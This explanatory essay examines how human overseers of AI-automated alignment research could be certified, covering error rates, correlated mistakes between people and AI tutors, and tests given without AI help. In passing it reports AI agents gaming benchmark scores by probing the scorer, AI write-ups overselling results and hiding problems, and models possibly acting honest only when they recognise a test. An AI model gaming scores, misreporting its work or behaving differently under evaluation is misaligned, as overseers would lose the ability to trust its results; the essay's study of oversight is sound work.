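# Certifying that a rapidly trained alignment overseer has independent judgment

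## What an alignment overseer does and why a certificate might be wanted

AI alignment is research on making AI systems safe and obedient to human intent. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. AI agents, which are programs that use language models to plan, write code and run experiments with little supervision, now do a growing share, called automated alignment research. Someone must still decide whether the results are sound enough to act on. An alignment overseer is a person who does this by reading a piece of safety research and either accepting its conclusion or flagging it as flawed.

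Developers use such research to justify releasing a model, so an overseer who accepts a wrong result may help bring a dangerous model into use. With a certificate for overseers, which is hypothetical, an examining body would state that a named person makes these decisions well, even when AI assistance is absent or wrong. What the certificate would have to attest depends on the work overseers now do. Two projects that the AI company Anthropic published in 2026 give a fairly detailed picture of that work.

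### What the agents do and what people still judge

Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave a team of agents built on Anthropic's Claude model an open problem called weak-to-strong supervision. It is a small stand-in for the day when people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model labels training examples and makes many mistakes, and a strong model learns from those labels. The researcher looks for a training method that makes the strong model perform as well as it would have done with correct labels. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

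(performance with the new method − weak model's performance) ÷ (performance with correct labels − weak model's performance)

A score of 0 means no improvement on the weak model, and 1 means that the bad labels did no harm. Two of the paper's authors spent seven days tuning four known methods to predict which of two chat replies people prefer, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

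The overseer's work starts when a score of 0.97 suggests that the problem is solved. The agents also found ways to raise scores without solving anything. They could submit predictions without limit and see the score each time, so they worked out the correct label for a test question by changing only that answer and checking whether the score rose. On a coding task, they were supposed to learn from the weak model's labels which programs were correct, but they wrote tests and ran the programs instead. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks.

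The honest results also took judgment to interpret. The best method carried over to mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they applied the method badly rather than that it cannot work at that scale. The score does not show whether the agents have solved weak-to-strong supervision or found something that works only on small models and one kind of data. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having ideas and running experiments to designing good evaluations.

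Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents work on ten known failures, among them deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents devised training methods for small open models, and a separate program scored each trained model on public benchmarks. For every failure, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then collected 30 ideas for fixing seven of the ten failures from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven.

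Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a fair comparison. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues read the results as support for a division of labor in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

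Cheating was rare in this project. An automated monitor caught it in 39 of 1,601 methods, and most of those agents had only re-run the same training in the hope of a lucky score. A result that involved no cheating or concealment better illustrates the overseer's job. Every reported method passed a required check that it did not damage the model's general abilities. Yet scores on a test of following instructions fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The samples were so small that the check let through any drop below roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues explain this in an appendix, adding that the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that ability is unchanged. Someone who read only that the methods preserve general capability would still be misled, and a good overseer would have asked how large a drop the check could miss.

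### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

Answering that kind of question is hard to automate. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) helps explain why by placing research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether they have been met. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are crisp tasks. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and competent experts may disagree about the answer, as when they decide what a paper's results imply. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if no one can write down the rule for deciding. The troublesome fuzzy tasks are those where human judgment errs systematically, which Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise.

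Alignment research relies heavily on judgment because developers cannot safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers instead measure proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and somebody has to judge how much these reveal about the real case. Bowkis and colleagues describe early stages of automation in which people do most of this work. They judge whether a result holds outside the experiment, whether a model has improved or has only learned to satisfy the metric, and whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient. In later stages, AI agents also write the safety assessments, and people act more like a funding body that reads the results of its grants.

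Even crisp work has fuzzy parts, since an agent that searches a model for bad behavior has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to interpret a conversation and what to include in the write-up. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports from his own experience that AI systems often oversell their work and fail to mention problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks. This isn't a measured rate, but it is a reason not to trust an agent's write-up without checking it. Bowkis and colleagues also argue that reviewers may miss AI mistakes more easily than human ones, partly because training for human approval tends to leave the errors that people don't notice.

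### Why developers might train overseers late and fast

In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (2023), Leike, then at OpenAI, said he expected AI to take over one type of research task after another while researchers concentrated on whatever remained. He wanted AI to do 99 or even 99.9 percent of the tasks, which he thought could multiply research output by up to a thousand. If researchers do only what AI cannot yet do, their job changes with each generation of AI, so it is hard to train people for it years ahead.

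*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes two further pressures. Alignment is a young field with few experts who can give feedback on research, and if AI speeds up AI development, safety work may have to happen very fast. Together, these pressures could leave a developer with far more research than its experts can read, and with agents that can also explain methods, set exercises and mark answers. Training new overseers in weeks, with AI as the tutor, would then be an obvious thing to try. This last step is an inference; neither Leike nor Carlsmith proposes it in these passages. The risk is that people who learned from an AI what a good experiment looks like may share its blind spots, or may do well only while it is there to prompt them.

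A certificate would serve people who cannot check the overseer themselves, such as an executive who signs off a release or a regulator who reads the developer's safety case. They would learn from it that, when reviewing unfamiliar research without reliable AI help, the overseer finds most of the important flaws and rejects little sound work. Bowkis and colleagues list careful selection and training of judges among the ways to improve supervision. They do not describe an examination for judges, and they expect such measures to be insufficient on their own because human judgment has limits that selection cannot remove.

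### The argument for testing

A manager without expertise in alignment may not be able to pick good overseers by reputation and interview, as employers do for most jobs. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) argues that it takes some expertise to tell real experts from charlatans and from people who are confident and clueless. It opens with a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some transparent. The client does not know enough to see that the request makes no sense. A client who cannot tell good work from bad also does not notice when the work fails, and so cannot improve matters by trial and error.

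Wentworth applies the principle to people who hand research to an AI, but it also applies to choosing overseers. A manager who cannot judge alignment research will struggle to tell who judges it well, and a candidate who has just spent weeks with an AI tutor may have all the right vocabulary. A test gives the manager a record of which flawed reports the candidate flagged and which the candidate let through, which is better evidence than an impression. The manager can read that record without expertise, but writing the test requires expertise and is difficult because much of alignment has no agreed answers.

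Wentworth also thinks partial understanding helps. In one of his examples, an employee with tools for looking inside a model reports that the model is only predicting the text that usually follows the question. The boss concludes that the model is not trying to deceive anyone and that its answers can be trusted. But the text that usually follows a question need not be a true answer to it. A boss who had thought about failures other than deception would be more likely to notice the mistake, though far from certain to. This is encouraging for rapid training, which can hardly produce more than partial understanding, and it suggests that a test should measure degrees of ability.

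A reader who replied beneath Wentworth's post raised the serious objection that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. If that were mostly false, the reader argued, someone who solved alignment would fail to convince most of the people who matter that the solution was correct. Carlsmith answers the same worry in more detail by comparing how people evaluate different kinds of research. Sometimes they only have to see whether a number went up. In ordinary science they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new experiment would test it, or they check a proof, and humanity has a good record at this. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes much work on threat models and safety cases, no experiment or proof is available when the decision is due, so people can only think and argue, and their record is much weaker. Carlsmith concludes that developers should be comparatively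 hopeful about delegating research that experiments or formal methods can check, and that they could then use a great deal of it to get better at evaluating the rest.

Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research*, goes further and argues that the people who grade an AI's work during training need not hold correct opinions themselves, so long as they can recognize when the AI handles evidence well. He compares them to the sweepers who guide a curling stone. A commenter objected that the worry was about subtly bad work that is hard to tell from good work, not plainly bad work. Clymer replied that AI trained in his way would find such problems to the extent that humans identify the subtle mistakes. His proposal therefore still requires knowing whether the graders can identify them.

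Carlsmith's distinction narrows the case for a certificate. If a further experiment can easily settle a question, the developer should run it and worry less about who read the report. But the drop in instruction-following that passed Chen and colleagues' check came from ordinary experimental work with plenty of numbers, and someone still had to ask the right question about it. Carlsmith also regards a safety case as partly conceptual, since someone must combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Tested judgment is needed most for that work, but test items are easiest to write for tasks with clear-cut answers, where the choice of reviewer matters least.

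### Hits, false alarms and false passes

An overseer might have to review a report by AI agents on a new training method. Before training, the model lied in 40 of 100 test conversations; afterwards it lies in 2. The agents conclude that the method removes deception. The code runs, the arithmetic is correct, and a second team that repeats the experiment gets the same numbers. However, the conversations are stored in a folder with "evaluation" in its name, and the model can see that name. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to be honest only when it recognizes a test. The measurements are correct, but they don't show that the method removes deception. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent could alert the model under test by naming a file "scheming_test.py". They think a human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake.

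A flaw is a defect that would change the report's conclusion, such as the clue in the folder name, but not a misspelled heading. An overseer who flags the report scores a hit, and one who accepts it misses the flaw. An overseer who flags a copy of the report with a neutral folder name and no other flaws raises a false alarm.

Over many reports these verdicts give two rates. The hit rate is the share of flawed reports that the overseer flags as flawed, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound reports that the overseer flags as flawed. Suppose that an overseer reads 100 reports, 20 of them flawed:

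| | Overseer flags | Overseer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed reports | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Sound reports | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The hit rate is 15/20, or 75 percent, and the false-alarm rate is 8/80, or 10 percent. Neither figure means much alone. An overseer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate, but the developer learns nothing from the verdicts.

An executive who relies on the overseer will want to know something else, namely how many of the accepted reports are flawed after all. Here it is 5 of 77, or about 6.5 percent. With hit rate *H*, false-alarm rate *F* and a share *p* of flawed reports among all those submitted, the general formula is

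*p*(1 − *H*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *H*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*)]

If half of the submitted reports were flawed, about 22 percent of the reports the same overseer accepted would be flawed, even with no change in the overseer's ability. Because the safety of what a person approves also depends on the quality of the agents' work, a certificate can attest at most to that person's two rates.

A false pass occurs when an examiner certifies someone who lacks the ability the certificate attests. Suppose a candidate takes the examination with help from her AI tutor. The tutor suggests checking whether the model could have recognized the test, she finds the folder name, and she passes after catching 75 percent of the flawed reports. At work, her AI assistant misses such clues, and on her own she catches only 25 percent. Of the next 20 flawed reports, she accepts 15 where her employer expected 5, and the employer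 has no reason to recheck any of them. Wrongly refusing to certify a capable person deprives the developer of an overseer when it has few, but puts no unsound report into use unless the developer, short of reviewers, lets some reports through unread.

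## What "independent judgment" means

The candidate in the last example passed because her AI tutor told her what to look for, and an examiner could have found that out by taking the tutor away. If she had fully absorbed the tutor's advice, taking it away would have changed nothing, but she would still overlook whatever the tutor overlooks. By independent judgment, people may mean the ability to judge without help or the ability to notice what one's tutor misses. They also often mean that the judge has nothing to gain from the verdict.

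### Three senses

Unaided performance is how well a person judges new cases without AI assistance. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) sets out what a test of it would need, in the context of online fact-checking. The person must work without the AI system or anything equivalent to it. The items must be new, since old ones may only test memory, and some time must pass after practice, so that a short-lived effect isn't mistaken for learning. The examiner must also state which other resources the person may use, because tests with and without web search measure different abilities, even if neither allows AI.

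Error independence is the degree to which an overseer's mistakes do not coincide with those of the AI that trained or assists them. It depends on which flaws the overseer misses, not just how many. An overseer who misses 30 percent of flaws is a useful check on an AI if she catches most of the flaws it misses, but nearly useless if she misses all of those too.

An overseer has no stake in a verdict when their pay, career and reputation do not depend on it. Rules on auditors' financial independence are meant to ensure this.

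Each of these can occur alone. Take again the report on a model that could recognize a test from the name of a folder:

- A researcher invented the training method and needs the report accepted to win a promotion. She reviews without AI and finds most errors in code and statistics. But an AI taught her to review, and like the AI she never asks whether the model could tell that it was in a test. She has unaided performance and nothing else.
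- A newcomer can't follow a technical paper until an AI assistant explains it. Once it has, he asks naive questions that the assistant never raises, such as why the folder has "evaluation" in its name. He also owns shares in the developer. His mistakes differ from the assistant's, but he is helpless without it and he is not disinterested.
- A retired civil servant with no connection to the developer copies out whatever verdict the AI gives. She has no stake, and that is all she has.

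An examiner can measure unaided performance and error independence, but not whether the overseer will have a stake in a particular report. That depends on her position in relation to that report, and can change from one day to the next. Because no product launch depends on the exam, a good score shows that the candidate can find flaws but not whether she will report them when her employer is waiting to release a model.

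### Knowledge and habitual disagreement

An overseer could know how to explain every step in training a language model and still accept the report because it never occurred to her that the model might see the folder name. Subject knowledge usually reduces the number of flaws a person misses, but the flaws she still misses may be the same ones the AI misses, especially if the AI taught her the subject.

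Disagreement with the AI is an even worse guide to independence. Suppose a reviewer waits for the AI's verdict on each report and then gives the opposite one. He catches every flaw the AI misses, but he also accepts every flawed report it flags, and his verdicts depend on it completely. A reviewer whose errors were unrelated to the AI's would usually agree with it, because both would usually be right. If each judged 90 percent of reports correctly, both would be right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent, so they would agree on 82 percent. Only the pattern of their errors can show whether the reviewer is independent.

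### How often both miss the same flaw

Suppose that the AI misses a share *a* of flaws and the overseer, working separately, misses a share *b*. If their misses are unrelated, both miss a share *ab*. To allow for a relation, write down a 1 for each flaw that the AI misses and a 0 for each that it catches, and do the same for the overseer. Let φ be the ordinary correlation between the two columns. By definition, φ is the amount by which the share that both miss exceeds *ab*, divided by the product of the columns' standard deviations, √(*a*(1 − *a*)) and √(*b*(1 − *b*)). Rearranged, this gives

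share that both miss = *ab* + φ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3, out of 1,000 flaws the AI misses 200 and the overseer 300. How many both miss depends on φ:

| φ | Both miss | Of the AI's 200 misses, the overseer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 (6%) | 140 |
| 0.25 | about 106 (11%) | 94 |
| 0.5 | about 152 (15%) | 48 |
| 0.76 (the maximum here) | 200 (20%) | 0 |

The share of flaws that both miss can't exceed 20 percent, because the AI misses only 20 percent. The overseer's hit rate is 70 percent in every row. An executive who knows only that figure would expect her to catch 140 of the 200 flaws the AI misses, but she might catch none of them.

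An overseer can get a low joint-miss figure without any skill. Someone who flags reports by tossing a coin misses half the flaws at random, so φ is 0 and 10 percent of the flaws get past both the coin and the AI. That figure is lower than a competent overseer's with φ at 0.5, but the coin also flags half of the sound reports.

A positive φ also doesn't prove that the AI passed its mistakes on. Suppose half of all flaws are easy and half are hard. The AI misses none of the easy ones and 40 percent of the hard ones, while a person who has never used AI misses 10 and 50 percent. The overall rates are again 20 and 30 percent. Even if their misses are unrelated within each group, both miss the same 10 percent of all flaws, and φ is about 0.22, because both miss more of the hard flaws. To find out what the tutoring did, the examiner would have to compare AI-trained candidates with equally skilled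 people who learned some other way.

Measuring φ also takes many items. In an examination with 40 flawed reports, an AI that misses 20 percent of the flaws misses only eight, and those eight provide most of the evidence about whether the candidate would catch flaws the AI misses. The examiner could add more reports that the AI is known to get wrong, but would then have to correct for that selection when estimating φ.

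### Whether people keep an AI's mistakes

The closest evidence on whether learning from an AI raises φ comes from experiments in which an AI gives systematically wrong advice about one kind of case. The experimenters then check whether the advice influenced people's own judgments.

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had people diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained 2,500 cells in two colors, and the diagnosis depended on which color was more common. A simulated AI gave correct advice except on pictures with 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light, where it was always wrong. People working alone misjudged only about 5 to 7 percent of those pictures.

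In the second experiment, with 199 participants, one group classified 60 pictures with the AI's advice and the other without it, and then both classified 25 more without it. On the mix that the AI had always got wrong, the formerly assisted group made errors 18 percent of the time, against 5 percent for the group that never had help. Vicente and Matute also included five evenly split pictures, which have no right answer. The formerly assisted group classified an average of 2.91 of the five in the direction of the AI's error, and the other group 2.15, so the habit spread slightly to a kind of picture on which the AI had never advised.

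A third experiment, with 197 participants, lengthened the unaided phase to 40 pictures. People who began with the AI misjudged 37 percent of the problem pictures while it was advising them and 33 percent afterwards. People who began alone misjudged 7 percent before the AI advised them and 37 percent while it did, although Vicente and Matute had hoped that starting alone would protect them. Overall, 80.7 percent of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the advice.

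Because the drop from 37 to 33 percent was so small, these participants would have shown hardly any "tool-removal cost" on the problem pictures. Trattner uses this term for the immediate difference that having the tool makes to a person's performance. This matters for certification because an examiner who looked only for lower scores after the AI was removed might conclude that the participants did not depend on it, when in fact they had adopted its mistake.

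Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People may need time to start looking carefully again after following advice for a while, or they may have learned a new and wrong rule. Vicente and Matute lean towards the second explanation because errors in the third experiment did not fade and because the habit also appeared with the half-and-half pictures.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked people to answer before they saw the AI's answer, so they could not simply copy it. Participants saw twelve faces for half a second and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. The right answer was "sad" exactly half the time, but the AI said "sad" in about 65 percent of cases. Before working with the AI, 50 participants said "sad" 49.9 percent of the time. While they worked with it, their own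 first answers were "sad" 56.3 percent of the time on average, and 61.4 percent in the last block. Another 50 people, who saw other participants' answers instead, did not drift toward "sad". Those answers were much less biased than the AI's, however, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dealing with a machine. People who were told the AI was a person still drifted, but less.

In a further experiment, people and algorithms estimated how many dots on a screen were moving right. One algorithm always estimated too high. Another was just as inaccurate on average, but its errors went in both directions. Only the algorithm with the consistent error biased people's own estimates in its direction. An accurate algorithm improved people's estimates, cutting their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. This is encouraging for AI tutoring in general, because people learned from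 an accurate source. The results also suggest that trainees may pick up a tutor's consistent errors, while its random ones may cancel out. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the measured influence was the same.

Warning people that an AI can make mistakes may help somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 243 people did the tissue task, some after reading that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. In the unaided phase, people who had used the AI without a warning misjudged 24 percent of the problem pictures, compared with 15 percent for those who had read the warning and 6 percent for those who had never had assistance. The difference between the two assisted groups was not statistically significant, and they had done about equally badly while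 the AI was advising them (32 and 35 percent). An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 198 people, did find fewer errors after the warning. On this evidence, it is worth telling trainees that their tutor is fallible, but the warning is far from sufficient.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to trained experts. The participants were students and online volunteers without relevant expertise, and the later tissue experiments took only about 15 minutes. Glickman and Sharot say that they do not know how long the effect lasts. Someone who has reviewed research for years has other grounds for rejecting bad advice. However, the participants in the tissue task got it wrong even though they could see the right answer on the screen, and an overseer reading a report on deception can't check it that way. Vicente and Matute mention one case study of professionals, by Kwong and colleagues,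 in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe that the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria and adopted them, but a case study can't settle whether experts in general are affected. The experiments show that people can easily inherit errors, but they don't provide a value of φ to assume for an overseer.

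### Whether different models make different mistakes

A developer might try to avoid the problem by using one company's model to tutor the overseer and another's to assist the overseer at work. If the two models make different mistakes, the assistant would catch much of what the tutor taught the overseer to miss.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap. They start from an existing measure called error consistency:

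(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong, and agreement "by chance" is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would show. Unrelated models score 0, and models that err on exactly the same questions score 1. The AI and the overseer in the table score about 0.48 when φ is 0.5. On multiple-choice questions, the measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so Goel and colleagues designed a version that accounts for which answers each model favors and how strongly.

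They applied it to 130 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after a correction for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model correct on 71 percent of questions and a Llama model correct on 67 percent, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version. If this carries over from models to people, an AI tutor that also grades its trainees would favor those who share its mistakes.

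*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate models overlap more in their errors. A Google model and a model from another company, Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22 percent of all questions. No public document connects the two models. A buyer therefore can't assume that models from different companies make independent errors.

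Work from 2026 on newer material also suggests that models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent, though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions. Weak models also lower a vote's accuracy, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared a GPT model with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of them wrong. The models were confident in the wrong answers they shared, but with so few questions, the tendency to pick the same wrong option was not statistically significant.

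These figures measure different things. The 87 percent describes which wrong answer models choose once they have erred, and is weak evidence of how often they err together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that combines the two: among pairings in which at least one model is wrong, the share in which both give the same wrong answer. For missed flaws, with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3, that share is about 14 percent when φ is 0 and 44 percent when φ is 0.5.

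None of this work measured people, and nearly all of it used multiple-choice questions, which are very different from research reports. Still, it gives reason to doubt that switching to another company's model will provide independent judgment. The developer would have to test both models on flawed research reports to see whether the second catches what the first misses.

### Four candidates

The definitions are easier to judge when they have to deal with awkward people.

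**The reciter.** A candidate has memorized her tutor's checklist and works through it without any AI. If she finds the flaws in reports that are new to her, her unaided performance is real, and it would be odd to mark her down for having been taught a good routine. But if the checklist covers every planted flaw in the examination, the examiner learns only that she can apply it. Her error independence is probably low, because she misses what the checklist's author left out, but it need not be zero. An AI may fail to apply its own checklist to a long report, and a person who applies it every time would then catch things the AI misses. To test whether she can find flaws that the checklist doesn't cover, the examiner can include some in the examination.

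Unaided performance has to mean telling flawed reports from sound ones, and error independence has to cover false alarms as well as misses. Otherwise, an overseer who rejects every report would seem ideal. He needs no AI, has no stake and misses no flaws, so the formula gives a joint-miss share of zero, and φ is undefined because *b*, his miss rate, is 0. But he also flags every sound report. If *a* and *b* instead stand for the AI's and the overseer's false-alarm rates, the formula gives the share of sound reports that both wrongly flag. His *b* is then 1, so he repeats every false alarm that the AI raises.

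**The candidate who can't code.** This candidate decides for himself what to check and what the results mean, but an AI has to write and run the code. Whether he performs unaided depends on which resources the examiner allows, so Trattner's insistence on stating them is useful here. A certificate could properly state that he judges well with a tool that runs the analysis he specifies. Keeping the tool to that role is difficult. A coding agent asked to "check whether the effect is real" will choose the comparison, drop some data and write a summary, and so do part of the judging. The examiner could require him to specify each analysis and give him only the raw output. He could still be misled by a coding mistake he can't see, so the certificate should not cover such mistakes.

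Suppose two overseers learned from the same teacher. Each passes certification without AI help, and they never confer. The developer has both read every report and rejects any report that either one flags. If each misses 30 percent of flaws and their misses are unrelated, 9 percent of flaws get past both. If their misses are correlated at φ = 0.5, 19.5 percent get past both, and the second reader catches only about a third of the flaws the first one misses, rather than the 70 percent the developer was counting on. Certifying each overseer separately can't reveal this, because φ has to be measured on the pair. Using different teachers might lower φ, but the evidence on shared mistakes between models suggests checking first.

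With a larger panel, even checking every pair may not be enough. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of research papers can have dependencies that no pair within it shows, and the same is possible for people. For example, three overseers might each miss half of a set of very hard flaws, with no correlation between any two. If their misses were fully independent, all three would miss one flaw in eight. But if every flaw were missed by either exactly one overseer or all three, they would all miss one flaw in four, even though each pair would still look independent.

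## Examinations with AI assistance withheld

A withheld-assistance examination tests candidates on new cases without the AI help they trained with. By the end of a course with an AI tutor, a developer has a mark for every practice report its trainees reviewed, but those marks are a weak basis for certification because the trainees earned them with the tutor's help. In several experiments, people's scores with AI were a poor guide to their scores without it.

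### Scores with and without AI

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a trial in mathematics classes at a Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, and the trial took up four 90-minute sessions. One group practiced with GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot. Another used GPT Tutor, a version that gave hints but not answers. The rest had no AI, and everyone then took a test without it. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to the students who had no AI:

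| | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | about the same |

The students without AI performed worst during practice, but on the test they matched the GPT Tutor group and beat the GPT-4 group. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), suggests that students used GPT-4 as a "crutch" while practicing.

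An experiment with programmers is closer to reviewing research than school mathematics is, because it tested whether people could find mistakes in code. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 developers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks with Trio. Half of them could also use a chat assistant, which would write the whole solution on request. A few minutes later, everyone took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind Trio, on what pieces of code do and on what is wrong with them.

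The developers who had used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for those who had not, according to a summary by Anthropic, where the research took place. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The largest difference was on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned to debug by getting stuck, since they typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Judged only on finishing the tasks, the AI group would have looked stronger, because everyone in it finished both, while four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time.

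Scores varied widely among the AI users. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and grouped these users by how they had worked. Twelve people had let the assistant write most of the code or fix their errors, and their three groups averaged between 24 and 39 percent. Another twelve had asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions, and their groups averaged between 65 and 86 percent. Each group had only two to seven members, and people chose their own way of working, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The 86 percent came from two people who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood. Their work looked much like that of the four people who pasted in code without asking anything and averaged 39 percent, so an examiner reading a trainee's logs could easily confuse the two approaches.

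An overseer can also fail by giving up too early and accepting a report without finishing the checks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured persistence in three online experiments with American adults. Some participants solved fraction problems or reading questions with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the right answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems. The others worked without AI throughout, and everyone could skip problems without penalty.

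| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved: after AI / never AI | Skipped: after AI / never AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept those who passed with the assistant's help. The second experiment used a pretest instead, and the gap shrank to six points. The difference in skipping in that experiment could be due to chance. In all three experiments, extra skipping could explain at most about half of the gap in problems solved, even if participants would have solved every extra problem they skipped.

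The second experiment also shows the pattern seen among the programmers. People who said they had mostly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had AI. Again, participants chose how to use the assistant. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of exposure. They paid nothing for right answers, so a candidate whose job depends on an examination will probably try harder than their participants did.

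None of this shows how accurately an assisted score predicts unassisted performance. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested this with 124 people, using puzzles in which five clues fix the order of six objects. Everyone worked alone at the start and again at the end. In between, about two-thirds could buy hints, each of which put one object in its correct place. Wu and colleagues predicted people's final speed, in correct objects per minute, from their speed in the middle phase. The prediction was too high by 0.22 on average for people who had bought hints and too low by 0.15 for the rest. The hint buyers' final average was 3.42, so the overestimate was only about 6 percent. But this bias favors the people who relied on help, whom a certificate is supposed to identify.

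This is weaker evidence than the paper's summary suggests. Participants chose for themselves whether to buy hints. The comparisons between randomly assigned groups rest partly on one-sided tests with a lenient 10 percent significance threshold, and all groups were equally accurate in the final phase. People with cheap hints took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people without access to hints, but that would be a small loss for an overseer with enough time. Wu and colleagues also found that the number of hints a person bought did not predict how much that person improved. The share of time spent thinking before the first hint did predict improvement slightly, though they point out that this is a correlation.

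### Training with AI that does no harm

People can learn from AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes report that a study session without AI raised test scores by about one standard deviation. Access to AI added roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move an average student past about 60 percent of the comparison group. Part of the gain was still there a week later. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) reviews this trial of 211 students and notes that the gains came mainly from students who used the AI to explain concepts. Students who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

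In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. The group with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than the group without help and did not differ significantly from the group with human hints. Fan also describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 adults practiced empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them, and improved by nearly a standard deviation. Karny and colleagues, cited by Trattner, found that AI helped people with a decision task while it was available and neither harmed nor improved their skill afterwards.

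In the more successful designs, the learner usually does the work and the AI comments on it, but this isn't always enough. Fan reports a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which novices who got only prompts for reflection often failed to act on them, and did better when the feedback also included specific changes to make. An AI-taught course for overseers might still work quite well if trainees had to review each report before the tutor commented.

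The studies with longer follow-up are less encouraging, though few isolate the effect of AI. In a trial by Barcaui, which Fan also reviews, students who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later. The evidence Trattner cites on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues compared unassisted examinations before and after clinics introduced AI. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Other things in the clinics may also have changed over that time.

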